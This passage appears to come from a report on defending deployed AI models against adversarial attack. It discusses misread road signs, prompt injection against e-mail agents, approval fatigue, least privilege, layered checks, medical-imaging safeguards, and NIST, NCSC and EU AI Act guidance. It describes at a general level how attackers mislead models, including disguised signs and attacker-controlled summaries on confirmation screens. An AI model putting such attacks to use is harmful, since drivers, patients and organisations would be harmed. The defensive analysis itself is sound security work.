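For the invoice, the designer can make this small by shrinking $A$, because not paying is nearly always tolerable. For a car approaching a junction, $A$ might contain "brake" and "continue". Continuing is dangerous at a red light, and braking hard is dangerous at a green light with a lorry close behind, so the rules cannot select a safe action without correct information about the road.

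Extra information can help with particular errors. If the model reads a 30 sign as 80, the car can compare the reading with a map and take the lower limit. But if an attacker hides a temporary 30 sign at roadworks, the map may still show 80. An attacker can also make an 80 sign look like 30, and the same rule slows the car abruptly on a fast road. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar example in which stray road markings mislead a driverless car and may send it into oncoming traffic.

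Permissions can stop a model that reads medical scans from sending a scan to a stranger, but they can't stop it from missing a tumour. Writing a report is a permitted action even when the report wrongly says "no abnormality", so there may be no tool call to block.

### Choosing protection by use

**Content moderation.** The person who uploads an image controls all of it and can try many versions, so certificates that cover only small changes offer little protection. A moderation model only needs to be able to label an image or hold it back. The platform can limit the harm from a wrong label by having a person check any image before it reaches more than, say, 1,000 viewers. If 100,000 images a day reach that number and each check takes 20 seconds, checking takes about 556 hours a day, or 70 eight-hour shifts. Limiting how often an account can upload slows repeated attempts but inconveniences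 honest users who post a lot.

For office agents, the most useful measure is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. David C endorses a simple version, that a model processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads e-mail from strangers would then have no access to private files. The drawbacks are that the agent could not use those files to answer a stranger's question, and that someone has to maintain the permissions as jobs change.

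Human confirmation can cover the exceptions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An employee who has approved 500 harmless payments is likely to approve the next one without much thought. Confirmation should therefore be rare, and the screen should show the actual recipient and amount instead of the model's summary, which an attacker may control. Monitoring also helps, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker probably needs several attempts. But detailed logs may contain private data that the operator has to protect.

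**Medical imaging.** A model is safest when it supplements a doctor's work and replaces none of it. For example, the model may move urgent scans to the front of the queue, while a rule guarantees that a doctor reads every scan within 24 hours. A misled model can then delay a diagnosis by at most a day, though that may still be too long for a stroke. The doctor should read the scan before seeing the model's opinion, because a confident "no abnormality" could influence the reading. Having a doctor read every scan gives up most of the labour the model might have saved. A hospital that lets the model remove scans from the queue saves that labour but has no independent check when the model misses something.

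**Vehicles and robots.** Independent sensors provide information that permissions cannot. Radar can detect an obstacle even if an attacker has misled the camera, but it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red. Extra sensors also cost money and cause extra stops. If the camera and the radar each trigger one unnecessary stop per 1,000 kilometres, a car that brakes on either signal makes up to two. Warehouse robots are easier to make safe, because a separate controller can cap their speed and force and stop them when a person comes close, though this slows their work. The same approach gives a car less protection, because a sudden stop at motorway speed is itself dangerous.

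Layering checks helps in all of these uses if the checks fail for different reasons. Two detectors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but they may miss 10 per cent if the same attacks mislead both. Two vision-language models trained on similar pictures are likely to share errors, but a camera and a weight sensor are not. Each layer adds delay and false alarms.

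Sometimes the right choice is not to deploy the model. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk may not be a good use for a language model. The case is clearest when a mistake can cause irreversible harm and nothing independent of the model can catch it in time, as with a robot that moves among people and steers by one camera. Without the model, the operator loses the benefits of automation and keeps the errors of the existing process, which may be considerable.

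### What guidance and law require without a proof

Official guidance does not assume that a complete defence exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, provides a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. The guidelines, which NIST describes as voluntary, also warn of significant limitations in current defences and urge researchers to develop better ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. The NCSC favours limiting a system's actions with fixed safeguards over trying to keep malicious content away from the model, and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

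*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and other attacks. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It does not require a mathematical certificate or specify an attack budget.

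These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. An ordinary office agent may not count as high-risk, even if it can make payments.

The meaning of "appropriate" for a vision-language model remains unclear. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions that such standards would have to address. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not expressly require them to declare accuracy under attack. A hospital comparing two products may therefore have to ask for that figure or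 measure it itself.
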